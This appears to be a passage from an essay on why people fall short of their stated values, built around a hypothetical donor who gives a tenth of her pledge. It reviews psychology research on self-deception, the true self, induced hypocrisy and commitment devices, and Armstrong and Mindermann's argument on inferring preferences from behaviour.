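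Moore gives three reasons why people avoid information, drawn from work by Kate Sweeny and colleagues. The information might threaten a belief they like, oblige them to act, or make them feel bad. All three could apply to David Kugel, who traded for the fraudster Bernie Madoff for decades and, on Moore's reading of his trial testimony, avoided asking where the returns came from. By not asking, he could keep earning and believe that he had no part in a fraud. But someone who avoids a question for that long has probably guessed at the answer, and not asking would also have let him tell a court that he never knew. We can't tell from his silence whether he wanted to protect his belief or to be able to plead ignorance.

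Marta has less excuse than Dana's participants, since the information she avoids is about her own account. If she has never added up her donations, she doesn't know the total, but she does know that she hasn't checked. Her friends could reasonably blame her for not checking even if they accept that she didn't know the total.

### Remembering it better

Even someone who knew at the time that they fell short may not know it later. In 2020 Ryan Carlson and colleagues asked people to divide money with a stranger and then to recall how much they had given. Those who had been stingy tended to remember giving more than they had, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. The error was concentrated among people who had given less than they themselves considered fair. Participants who had not been responsible for the stingy decision didn't misremember it this way.

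The last two findings suggest that people had a motive for their errors. If they had just forgotten and guessed, those who had broken their own standard shouldn't have made more flattering errors than those who had kept it. The findings also make it likely that the standard mattered to them, because people with no standard would have had no such motive.

This reopens the possibility that people misperceive their own behaviour, which Batson's labelled coin seemed to rule out. They may see clearly what they are doing when they act and misremember it an hour later. Marta could know in March that she was skipping a payment, and by December remember having missed only one or two. She would then sincerely report a false total, although she never knew the truth and denied it at the same time. An account of self-deception as something that happens over time fits her case well, except that she needn't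 have planned to forget.

Paying participants for accuracy makes it less likely that they lied to look good, but doesn't rule it out, because someone might give up a small bonus to avoid admitting how little she gave. The researchers also asked about choices made only minutes earlier, which nobody would ask about again. Marta can look up her donations in her bank statement, and if she still misremembered them after reading it, that would be a different and much stranger kind of error.

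### Believing something because it helps

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim made the most direct attempt to show that people can know something and deny it. In their 1979 experiments, which Moore describes, participants recorded their voices, then listened to 30 clips and said which were theirs. Sensors measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which changes more when people encounter themselves than when they encounter others. Their skin responded to their own voice in much the same way whether or not they recognised it. Participants more often claimed someone else's voice as their own after the researchers had boosted their self-esteem, and more often disowned their own voice after the researchers had threatened it.

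Gur and Sackheim took this to show that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs, one of them unconscious. But a bodily reaction isn't clearly a belief. A person's skin might respond to a familiar sound without her judging, even unconsciously, that the voice is hers. Moore notes that most later research on self-deception looks at how people seek out, interpret and remember evidence, and doesn't try to show that they hold two contradictory beliefs at once.

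Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked people to hold an arm in very cold water. They told some that people with healthy hearts can bear this for a long time, and others that such people can bear it only briefly. Moore reports that 71% of participants changed how long they lasted in the direction they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart, and that most of them denied trying to. Holding out longer doesn't strengthen anyone's heart, so the result could reassure them only if they didn't know they were doing it on purpose. This gave them a reason not to know even without an audience, though some may have known and been embarrassed to admit it.

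Trivers's theory predicts that people will also believe false things because doing so makes them more convincing to an audience. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in 2019. Their participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, all participants privately estimated their results and could earn more if their estimates were accurate. Those who knew they would be trying to persuade someone were more confident that they had done well, and confidence made people more persuasive.

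This is better evidence of self-deception than the coin experiments provide, because a participant who knew the truth would have lost money by inflating her private estimate. While preparing for the interview, she might have become overconfident by going over the questions she had found easy. In that case she would be self-deceived on Alfred Mele's account but not on Donald Davidson's, since she would never have believed the unwelcome truth.

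However, the participants were judging their cleverness, not their generosity. They also had little evidence about how they had done, whereas people usually have a good idea of how much they have given away. To test whether the same thing happens with generosity, researchers could ask donors to estimate last year's donations in private, pay them substantially for accuracy, and check the estimates against their bank records. Half of the donors would already know that they were about to ask a roomful of colleagues to give as much as they had. If those donors overestimated their giving by more than the others did, the prospect of an audience would have changed what they believed. If both groups estimated accurately in private and inflated the figure only when they spoke to their colleagues, they would have known the true amount all along.

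## Which side of the conflict is the person's own

Suppose Marta estimates last year's donations correctly and admits that she fell far short. She can still say the real Marta wanted to pay, and something else in her booked the weekend. The gears to ascension makes a similar claim in the 2024 thread, where the "real me" is the one who cooperates out of care. A cynic could say instead that the real Marta is the one who books weekends. Either claim needs some fact that makes one side of the conflict hers, and her conduct is the obvious place to look for it.

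### What conduct can't settle

We can't tell what a person wants from her conduct, however much of it we observe, unless we also assume something about how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a computer could learn people's preferences by watching them. The same limit applies to Marta's friends when they try to infer what she wants from what she does.

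Their proof divides a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, measures how much she wants each thing she could do in each situation. The planner, *p*, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and bad habits. Her policy, π, lists what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behavior if *p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. So anything a person does is compatible with any set of wants, if her failures to act on those wants are large enough and of the right kind.

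Suppose Marta gives $50 whenever her colleague comes round collecting and keeps the money whenever he doesn't. The table gives four explanations, with invented numbers for how much giving is worth to her compared with keeping the money:

| | Giving when he comes | Giving when he doesn't | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent egoist | +3 | −5 | Does whatever is worth more to her |
| Incompetent altruist | +5 | +5 | Does whatever is worth more if someone reminds her, and otherwise keeps the money |
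| Reversed egoist | −3 | +5 | Does whatever is worth less to her |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Gives when he comes, whatever she wants |

The egoist values keeping the $50 at 5 units and her colleague's approval at 8. The altruist values keeping the money just as much, but values the help it brings to strangers at 10. The reversed egoist wants the opposite of everything the egoist wants but always does the opposite of what would achieve this, and all four behave identically.

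This result also applies to the tests suggested earlier, such as whether Marta would set up a standing order in private, because her policy already includes what she would do in each of them. If she set up the order, an egoist with a peculiar enough planner could have done the same. We reject that explanation because we assume that people don't usually go to trouble in secret for things they don't want. The assumption is sensible, and the tests are useful if we grant it.

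*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares it with a pair of physical theories that make the same predictions. No data can change how likely one is relative to the other, and anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But Marta's friends need to know which description of her is true, because nagging would help her if she is the altruist, and they should leave her alone if she is the egoist. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a helper does without knowing what someone wants, the loss is at least half the maximum possible for some of the things that person might want.

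Preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts does little to rule out the reversed egoist. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program can be used to work out what Marta does, so it can't be much shorter than a description of her conduct. The theory that she has no wants and just does these things adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed egoist needs only two more minus signs than the egoist, one for her wants and one for how she acts on them.

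Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation her friends would give is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and a full explanation would have to say why this effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation is very short. Their case that simplicity can't be used to tell someone's wants from the exact opposites is stronger than their case that it favours absurd explanations over sensible ones.

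People nevertheless often agree about each other's motives, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Someone who infers Marta's values from her bank statement assumes she is good at getting what she wants, while someone who infers them from her pledge assumes she is bad at it. The bank statement fits both assumptions equally well.

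### Looking inside, and asking

Two people who act identically may have different motives and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds an excellent hand at poker and must decide whether to call or fold against Bob, who has been betting confidently. If she wants his money, she may call because only one unlikely hand could beat hers. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may call because his confidence convinces her that he has that hand. We could tell which is true if we could see whether she judged her chances from the cards or from his manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

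This supports the hope, in the interpretability reading, that people could settle such disputes if they understood how each other's minds work. But to read Alice's mind this way, we would have to know which process in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and brain processes have no labels.

We could also ask the person which side is her own. In the blog post *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests that people have models of their own values and use the same models to interpret others, which is why they tend to agree about what others want. He adds that people who lie about their values grimace and hesitate much as they do when they lie about facts. If so, a person or computer trained to catch lies about facts could also learn about people's values by listening to what they say they care about.

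The method would work on someone who signed the pledge knowing that she didn't care, but not on Marta, who believes what she says. A commenter on the post raises this problem. He says he has seen people claim values they obviously lacked, and that most of them sincerely thought they were kind, or loved animals, and failed to notice their own behaviour. Armstrong also writes that we use people's self-models to define their values. If that were literally true, Marta couldn't be wrong about her values, and the self-deception reading would be false by definition. Treating her self-model as fallible evidence is more reasonable.

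Another commenter suggests making the question harder, because someone who says "I value animals" reveals little until they compare animals with something else. Marta could easily say that she cares about strangers, but she might hesitate to say that she cares more about feeding a family for a month than about a weekend at the coast.

Her answer may also depend on how we ask. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the order of the questions changed. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Marta might endorse the 5% after reading about a famine and reject it after reading about her pension. We would then need a reason to treat one of these answers as her own.

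### Endorsement and Huckleberry Finn

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is a person's own if she wants to act on it. He describes an addict who craves a drug and also wants not to take it. The addict sides with the second desire, because he wants it to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. If Marta wants her concern for strangers to win on payday, then Frankfurt's account supports the gears to ascension, and the weekend at the coast went against what the real Marta wanted.

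Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about another desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why it should have special authority. Marta might also want to be less bothered by her wish to be generous, and we would need another desire to decide between the two. Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, but he sees nothing good in doing so. On Watson's view, what Marta judges worth doing is most her own.

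That judgement may change. If temptation shifts people's judgements, as Richard Holton thinks, Watson's test gives one answer about which side is Marta's own on payday and another the following week. Watson later conceded that people can fully embrace a course of action that they don't think is best. Someone who calmly and happily books the weekend while agreeing that the charity needs the money more doesn't seem to be overcome by a desire that isn't her own.

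Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to challenge Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is helping to steal from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't do it when the chance comes, and blames himself for being weak. The two accounts suggest that the real Huck is the boy who would have returned Jim to slavery. Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves credit for helping Jim. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to help, although he still believes what his society taught him about slavery. With Timothy Schroeder, she argues that what matters is how well the motive behind an action fits with the rest of the person's beliefs and desires, whether or not she endorses it.

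If conduct can show that Huck is better than his principles, it can also show that Marta is worse than hers. Arpaly's view therefore supports the gears to ascension less than Frankfurt's does, because endorsing care isn't enough to make it central to who one is. But it doesn't simply favour the cynic, since Marta's spending is only part of her life. Her concern for strangers may be a larger part of her than her liking for weekends away if it also affects how she votes, what she reads and what keeps her awake. If it appears only when someone asks about her values, it is a small part of her, however sincerely she endorses it.

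### Where people locate the true self

Psychological research on how people decide which part of someone is the "true self" gives us a reason to distrust the answer when it is flattering. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desired other men but believed on reflection that this was wrong. The researchers asked whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

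Participants mostly attributed their own values to the man's true self. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to it and the disapproving one didn't, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people agreed with Frankfurt or Watson, they should have said that the man's belief belonged to his true self in both cases, and if they thought that raw feeling reveals who someone is, they should have said that it didn't in either case.

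In a study by Knobe and Erica Roedder, participants judged one of two men. The first believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an urge to discriminate. The second, loosely based on Huck, believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to an urge to treat people equally. Both wish they could get rid of the urge. Participants tended to say that the first man doesn't value discrimination but that the second does value equality. According to Newman and colleagues, when people consider an urge good, they are also less willing to call giving in to it weakness of will.

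Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, such as a neglectful parent who became a loving one, and said whether the true self or a "surface self" had caused the change. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four improvements and 2.1 of the four changes for the worse to the true self. The effect was clear but about half as large as in the original experiment.

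The results varied with the story. When someone overcame alcoholism, about 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with about 35% when someone became an alcoholic. The pattern was reversed for a boss, with 44% choosing the true self when the boss became kinder and 59% when the boss became crueller, although the kinder boss still scored slightly higher on a separate nine-point rating. So people don't always assume that everyone is good deep down.

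Participants' own values had a stronger effect than in the original study. On the nine-point scale, which measured how far a change came from the true self, liberals gave an average rating of 6.1 to changes towards liberal views and 4.9 to changes towards conservative views. Conservatives gave liberal changes 5.6 and conservative changes 6.6.

Most people probably apply the same idea to themselves. When asked directly, Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 83 out of 100 for goodness and other people's 72. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that even misanthropes think the true self is good, as do people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

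These results are another reason to treat the gears to ascension's remark about the "real me" as weak evidence, since almost anyone who values cooperation would say the same. But they don't rule out a caring self. The experiments mainly measured how people judge others in short stories, and a belief can be true even if people would hold it whether or not it was true. The experiments also don't support the cynic, who hasn't shown that the selfish side is any more real.

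The reply can also be read as a commitment. The gears to ascension says "I endorse" the caring side, and someone can endorse one of her motives without claiming that it lies deeper than the others. If Marta says, "I'm going to be the person who pays," the experiments can't prove her wrong, because she is making a promise. The test is then whether she acts on it and accepts criticism when she doesn't.

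On this reading, Marta can no longer say that the real her was generous all year and something else spent the money, because a commitment doesn't excuse the past. Committing to a value also doesn't make it a good one. Huck was committed to returning Jim, and he should have given up that commitment. Marta's commitment is worth keeping because strangers' lives matter, and it would be worth keeping even if most of her motives were selfish.

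### Conscious and unconscious preferences

Bloggers were having this argument long before 2024. In his post "Resolving Your Hypocrisy", Robin Hanson asks what someone should do when her ideals conflict with what she seems to be pursuing, a question raised by his work on hidden motives. She could improve her conduct to meet her ideals or lower her ideals to match her conduct, and to choose she has to decide which side to take.

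Scott Alexander's 2009 LessWrong post "Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?" compares two theories of a man who drinks too much and says he wants to stop. On what Alexander calls the naive theory, the man really wants to stop, and his unconscious mind keeps hijacking his actions. On the cynical theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind keeps telling a more respectable story. Alexander argues that the theories agree on the facts, since both say the conscious mind controls what the man says and the unconscious mind controls what he does. Their supporters differ only in which preference they call real and sympathise with.

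Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports much of this, since the same conduct fits both theories. Alexander goes too far if he means that the theories can't differ about anything else. They might differ about what happens inside the man, as the two explanations of Alice's bet do. A cynic who thinks the man consciously lies about wanting to stop is also making a factual claim, and private attempts to stop would be evidence against it. Alexander, for example, mentions that he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone.

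Alexander sides with the conscious mind, partly because he thinks only it can reason and respond to morality. Huck is a counterexample, because he was responding to something morally important about Jim while he consciously reasoned that he should turn Jim in. Alexander's choice is easier to defend in Marta's case, because her conscious judgement takes account of people she will never meet, and we have no sign that whatever leads her to book the weekends does too.

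Sarah Constantin's 2018 post "Player vs. Character" compares people to a role-playing game, in which a player designs a character and then acts through it. The player is the mind as a whole. It works mostly unconsciously, learning what brings success and building a personality to suit. The character is who the person feels they are. A player may build a kind character because kindness brings success, but the character can still be sincerely kind.

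This explains how Williams and the gears to ascension could both be partly right about Marta. It goes further than distinguishing evolutionary reasons from proximate motives, because the player is supposed to act during her lifetime and could make her less generous if generosity stopped paying. But a skilful, selfish player is another explanation that could fit almost anything she does. The player could be building her reputation if she gives, or saving her money if she doesn't. To test the idea, we would need to know in advance what the player wants and see whether her character changes when the rewards do.

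### Deceiving oneself because one values something

Self-deception may help cause people's failures to live up to their values. In *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure*, Jordan MacKenzie argues that people deceive themselves because of what they value, and that the deception then stops them from valuing it properly. Her main example is Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who sang terribly but believed she was an accomplished soprano. Jenkins surrounded herself with flatterers and dismissed bad reviews as jealousy. She wouldn't have needed to do this if she hadn't cared about singing well. MacKenzie can't sing either, but finding this out didn't devastate her because she doesn't care about singing.

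MacKenzie separates two parts of valuing. People endorse a value if they believe that it is worthwhile and that they ought to pursue it, and they embody the value if they live by it. She thinks self-deception often begins in the uncomfortable gap between endorsing a value and embodying it. She endorses watching acclaimed art films, for example, and has believed for more than five years that she will soon watch one in particular. But she has never deceived herself about how often she watches *The Great British Bake Off*, because she doesn't care whether she is the sort of person who watches it.

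The deception then widens the gap, because someone who can't bear to think that a relationship is in trouble won't try to mend it. MacKenzie also argues that self-deception is incompatible with valuing something properly, even when luck prevents any harm. People who value something should want to know how well they are serving it and be open to disappointment when they serve it badly, but Jenkins had neither the knowledge nor the disappointment.

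On this account, as on Sie's account of the coin tosses, Marta avoids the truth about herself because she cares about being good. But because she never adds up her donations, she doesn't see that she needs a standing order. The self-deception reading is then right that she deceives herself, but the failure reading is right that she holds the value, and her self-deception helps cause her failure to live up to it.

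A sceptic will answer that Marta really values something else, such as being admired. MacKenzie considers a man who believes he stays with his partner out of love but actually stays for security. She agrees that he values security, in the sense that he lives by it. But he can't admit this to himself because he wants to be someone who stays only for love, which is the value he endorses.

Her reply works better for the man than for Marta. It shows that he cares what kind of partner he is, not that he loves the woman he lives with. Similarly, Marta's self-deception may show that she wants to be someone who cares about strangers, without showing that she does. This wish could be the beginning of aspiration, in Callard's sense, or it could be vanity. MacKenzie's definition of endorsement is also easy to meet, since someone can believe a cause is worthwhile and feel little for it. Dan Williams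 could accept that Marta endorses generosity in this sense and still say she gives mainly for her reputation.

On Robert Trivers's theory, a person might deceive herself even if she doesn't endorse generosity at all. MacKenzie doesn't claim to fully explain how self-deception originates, and she leaves open why only some people who value a thing deceive themselves about it.

The two explanations make different predictions. MacKenzie says that if Jenkins had stopped caring about being a good singer, she would no longer have needed her self-deception, and it might have disappeared. Suppose Marta comes to believe that people have no duty to help strangers abroad, while her friends go on admiring those who do. If MacKenzie is right about her, she can read her bank statement calmly and admit that she gave $300. If the belief served to impress her friends, she still has a use for it and will go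 on overestimating what she gave.

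## What each reading recommends, and whether the remedies work

If Marta's friends want her to give the $3,000 she pledged, what they should do depends on why she gave only $300. For each reading, the table lists the suggested remedy and how we should expect Marta to act when nobody else will know, both if the reading is right about her and if it is wrong.

| Reading | What Marta is to blame for | Remedy | Counts for the reading | Counts against it |
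|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | Keeping a flattering belief she could have checked | Show her the real motive, or give her credit only for money she has paid | She sees her total, talks less about strangers and gives no more | She sees her total and pays the rest |
| Failure to carry out a value | Breaking a promise she still thought she should keep | If-then plans, defaults and binding commitments | She sets up a standing order and keeps it | She can afford a standing order but keeps finding reasons to wait |
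| Poor interpretability | Very little, unless she had the facts and ignored them | Records, feedback and observers | She gives more once she learns what prompts her gifts | She learns what prompts her gifts and changes nothing |
| Moral mediocrity | Aiming no higher than her colleagues while saying that she does | Change what her colleagues do, or argue her into a higher aim | Her gifts rise and fall with what she hears about theirs | She gives the same whatever they give |

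A remedy can work even if the reading that suggested it is wrong. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. So a remedy's success is weaker evidence for a reading if the remedy would also have worked on someone with a different problem.

### Confronting people with their lapses

Robin Hanson has tried to expose people's hidden motives on a large scale with *The Elephant in the Brain*, which has sold more than 60,000 copies according to *What Hidden Motives Imply*. But when Agnes Callard asks him in the Minds Almost Meeting conversation whether its readers now present their own motives differently, he says the book hasn't influenced most readers' behaviour very much, and probably hasn't changed how they see themselves in daily life either. This is only his impression, but it isn't surprising, because a book about people in general lets each reader think of somebody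 else. Marta, for example, could read it and think of two of her colleagues.

Psychologists have had more success with evidence about the person's own conduct. In a procedure called induced hypocrisy, people urge others to do something they already believe in, and recall times they failed to do it themselves. Aronson, Fried and Stone tried this with college students in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (1991), and found that it reduced denial and strengthened the students' intention to use condoms. In 1994 Jeff Stone and colleagues offered students condoms at a large discount to test whether they would act on such intentions. Of those who had gone through both steps, 83% bought some, compared with a third to a half of those who had gone through one step or neither.

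People who buy condoms are partly protecting themselves, so an experiment on saving water is closer to Marta's case. Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, approached 80 women on their way from a university swimming pool to the showers during a drought in California. Some answered questions that reminded them they sometimes wasted water, some signed a flyer urging others to take shorter showers, some did both, and some did neither. A second researcher showered nearby and secretly timed them.

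Women who had done neither step showered for about five minutes on average, those who had done one for about four minutes, and those who had done both for three minutes and 40 seconds. The women who did both took significantly shorter showers than those who did neither, but not significantly shorter than those who did only one. In each of the three groups that did at least one step, 14 of 20 women turned the water off while soaping, compared with 7 of 20 in the group that did neither. So the experiment doesn't show that people need both steps.

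Priolo, Pelt and colleagues pooled 38 studies, nine of them unpublished, in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (2019) and concluded that inducing hypocrisy strengthens intentions and changes behaviour. They also found signs that recalling one's lapses can be enough. However, researchers later found a moderate effect across 16 studies that had made the standard vivid and little or no effect across 19 that hadn't. Marta would probably do best to add up her donations with the signed pledge in front of her.

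This remedy may be less effective than the early experiments suggest. *Consistent or inconsistent?* reports an experiment with 222 participants in which making people aware of their inconsistency did not change their intentions to protect the environment. Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues (2024), in *Vicarious Dissonance*, reviewed related experiments in which people watch a member of their own group act inconsistently. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations, but it fell to about 0.22 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Many experiments on induced hypocrisy are small, so they may exaggerate its effect too.

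Another problem is that researchers often measure what people promise, and Marta already promises too much. In *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, Fointiat (2008) asked French students to hand out flyers for a road safety campaign. Only 16% agreed when she simply asked them, compared with 33% of those who first wrote an essay in favour of obeying traffic rules and listed their own offences. Among students who argued for the rules as a group before listing their offences, 63% agreed. But even they offered to hand out fewer than two flyers each on average, and Fointiat didn't report whether anyone handed them out. She also didn't test group discussion without the list of offences, so the discussion alone might have made students more willing.

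Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022), in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, measured both promises and conduct. They told some students that most of their fellow students disapproved of discrimination against French people of foreign origin and didn't practise it, then asked them to recall times when they had avoided or criticised foreigners. These students offered an anti-discrimination association an average of 45 minutes of their time, compared with about 10 minutes among students given neither the information nor the recall task. In a computer ball game, they threw the ball to a Black player 32% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group, a difference that could be chance, though they included that player sooner and with less hesitation. The procedure seems to have changed their conduct somewhat, but it changed their promises much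 more.

### Why people change when someone confronts them

Suppose Marta adds up her donations, is ashamed, and sends another $500. All four readings can explain the new donation. She may have held the value all along and needed only a reminder. She may have given the money so that she could go on believing she is generous. She may not have known how little she had been giving. Or she may have learned that she gave less than her colleagues and caught up with them.

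A 1997 experiment by Stone and colleagues helps separate the first two explanations. They made students feel hypocritical about condom use, then gave some of them only the chance to donate to a project for homeless people. Most donated, which suggests they wanted to feel better about themselves, since donating did nothing about the lapse they had just admitted. But when students could either donate or buy condoms, more than three-quarters bought condoms and few donated. If they had only wanted to feel like good people, either choice would have been enough. They seem to have wanted to correct this particular lapse, which supports the failure reading, although they may also have wanted to stop feeling inconsistent.

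*Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, which reports five studies with 774 participants, gives a different explanation. People who believed more strongly that others expected a certain behaviour responded more to the procedure, because they saw themselves as further from the norm. This fits moral mediocrity, which holds that people change when they discover that they have fallen below the standard around them. But a morally mediocre person aims to match what others do, not what they approve of, and someone who tries to do what others approve of may be aiming well above the average.

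Confronting people can also make them care less. *Saying, But Not Doing* treats making light of a lapse as another way to relieve discomfort. Fointiat also mentions finding no effect when participants recalled many serious transgressions. Marta missed most of a year's payments, so she may find it easier to decide that the pledge was silly than to admit how badly she broke it. Her friends would do better to mention the missed payments in February, when there are fewer of them to admit.

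### Redirecting motives through institutions

Hanson is more hopeful about changing policy than about changing readers. He tells Callard that specialists hold themselves to a higher standard of honesty about their own subject. Political scientists, for example, give campaigns more cynical advice than most people would, even if they think of their own votes idealistically. If people who design health policy understood what patients and families really want, they might find cheaper ways to provide it without the patients ever needing to know.

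His example of police misconduct shows how this could work. Most American police departments have an internal affairs unit that investigates officers, but it reports to the chief, and its findings might embarrass him. The chief may sincerely want to root out misconduct and still avoid looking for it. Moving the unit out of his control would help whether or not he understood his motives.

Similarly, Marta's charity could stop thanking people when they sign a pledge and instead thank them publicly when the money arrives. If Marta mainly wants credit, she would have to pay to get it. If she is weak-willed, the public thanks would give her another reason to pay when she is tempted to book a weekend away. The charity doesn't need to know which explanation is true, and her payments wouldn't reveal it.

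Callard doubts that specialists are an exception to Hanson's theory. If people manipulate others better when they don't know they are doing it, then managers and policy experts may also do their jobs better by staying naive. Hanson replies that lawyers know how trials really go, and literary agents know what publishers want, better than their clients do. He also relies on competition between policy proposals to limit the harm any one expert's motives can do. His examples show that professionals can be realistic about other people's motives, but they would also have to be realistic about their own motives to reform their profession.

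### Plans, defaults and commitments

A person who holds a value but fails to act on it needs help at the moment of acting. One simple aid is the if-then plan mentioned earlier, which psychologists call an implementation intention. Marta chooses the occasion in advance, so when it comes she doesn't have to remember the pledge or decide again whether to keep it.

In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer later reviewed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome and the people involved. For comparison, the treatments that Webb and Sheeran reviewed, which strengthened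 people's intentions, changed behaviour by 0.36.

Most of this research concerns health, study and laboratory tasks, and little concerns helping others. Voting is one of the closer cases, since a single vote rarely benefits the voter. Before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask some people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was about four percentage points higher among people who answered these calls. The whole increase came from people who lived with no other eligible voter, perhaps because larger households had already made plans. A four-point effect is useful in an election, but it is much smaller than Marta's shortfall.

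The review of 642 tests also found that plans help more when people are strongly motivated to reach the goal. So if a plan made Marta pay, that would be some evidence that she already wanted to. The evidence would be better if she had kept the plan to herself, because telling a friend would also make it a promise. But the interpretability reading could explain her success too. She may never have understood that she gives only when prompted, and the plan would prompt her anyway.

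Defaults require even less of people. Marta's employer could donate 5% of her salary to charity unless she opted out. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 tests of defaults in various areas of life and found an average effect of about 0.68 standard deviations. Defaults may do less for charities. Steffen Altmann and colleagues varied the suggested donation on an online platform across more than 600,000 visits. Many people gave exactly the suggested amount, but some of them would otherwise have given less and others more, and the total hardly changed.

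If Marta stayed in her employer's scheme, we would learn little about her values, because people who don't care about strangers also stay in when they leave the forms unopened. If she opted out in the first week, we would learn more, because she would have made some effort to break a promise she could have kept by doing nothing.

Binding commitments are harder to escape, and few people want them. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, and demand for commitment was also low in Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's giving experiment. Yet smokers offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't offered it, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

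Anna Breman's field experiments tested a milder commitment with people who already gave to a Swedish charity every month. Some were asked to increase their gift immediately, and others to agree to an increase that would begin later. Those who could wait agreed to increases about a third larger on average. The payments were automatic, so donors kept their promise by doing nothing, whereas the Copenhagen households had to pay by phone. But these donors had given every month for some time, so they were probably more committed than Marta.

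### Records and observers

If Marta's problem is that she can't see what she is doing, keeping a record should help even if nobody else reads it. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016) pooled 138 experiments and found that prompting people to monitor their progress towards a goal improved their results by 0.40 standard deviations. The effect was larger when people physically recorded their progress, and when they reported it or made it public. Most of these experiments were about health, and people tracked their progress rather than the reasons for it. The experiments therefore support giving Marta a running total, but don't show that she would benefit from learning about her colleague's influence.

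Making the record public adds an incentive. Alex Bradley and colleagues (2018) reviewed experiments on whether people are more generous when others can observe them, and found an average correlation of about 0.14. This is a small effect, equivalent to the average observed person giving more than about 61% of unobserved people do. Pictures of eyes don't appear to work as well, though. Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2017 and found no effect on generosity, although early experiments had suggested one.

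The effect of being watched can also wear off. In 30 Dutch churches, Adriaan Soetevent varied whether the collection used closed bags or open baskets, which let neighbours see each other's gifts. With baskets, people gave about 10% more to causes outside the church but no more to the church itself, and the increase faded during the experiment. Perhaps people got used to the baskets or noticed that their neighbours weren't looking.

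In other cases people keep behaving well after the audience has gone. Dickerson and colleagues cite research by Michael Pallak in which households that made a public commitment used less energy for six months or more. In *Influence*, Robert Cialdini describes how Pallak's team promised some Iowa homeowners that a newspaper would name them as fuel savers. The homeowners cut their gas use by about 12%. The researchers then wrote to say that no names would appear, and the homeowners saved about 15% for the rest of the winter. If they had wanted only the publicity, they should have stopped. They may have come to see themselves as people who save energy, or have found that a cooler house wasn't so bad.

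The homeowners' behavior suggests that a habit prompted by an audience can continue without one. If Marta published her donations for a year and then went on giving in private, her friends would have good reason to think that she cares now, though they still wouldn't know whether she had cared before.

### Oaths

An oath makes the standard hard to overlook without letting anyone see what a person does. In a 2025 study, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online game, then reported their income for tax, and could keep more by under-reporting it. Ten of the oaths detectably increased honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople were good at predicting which would work best.

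These participants were strangers on the internet, so they had little reputation to protect, though the researchers could still see what they reported. The oaths that worked may have reminded people of a value they already held. They may also have made cheating feel more like lying, so that people had to be honest to keep thinking well of themselves. Daniel Batson's account, that people avoid comparing their conduct with their standards, would explain the result either way.

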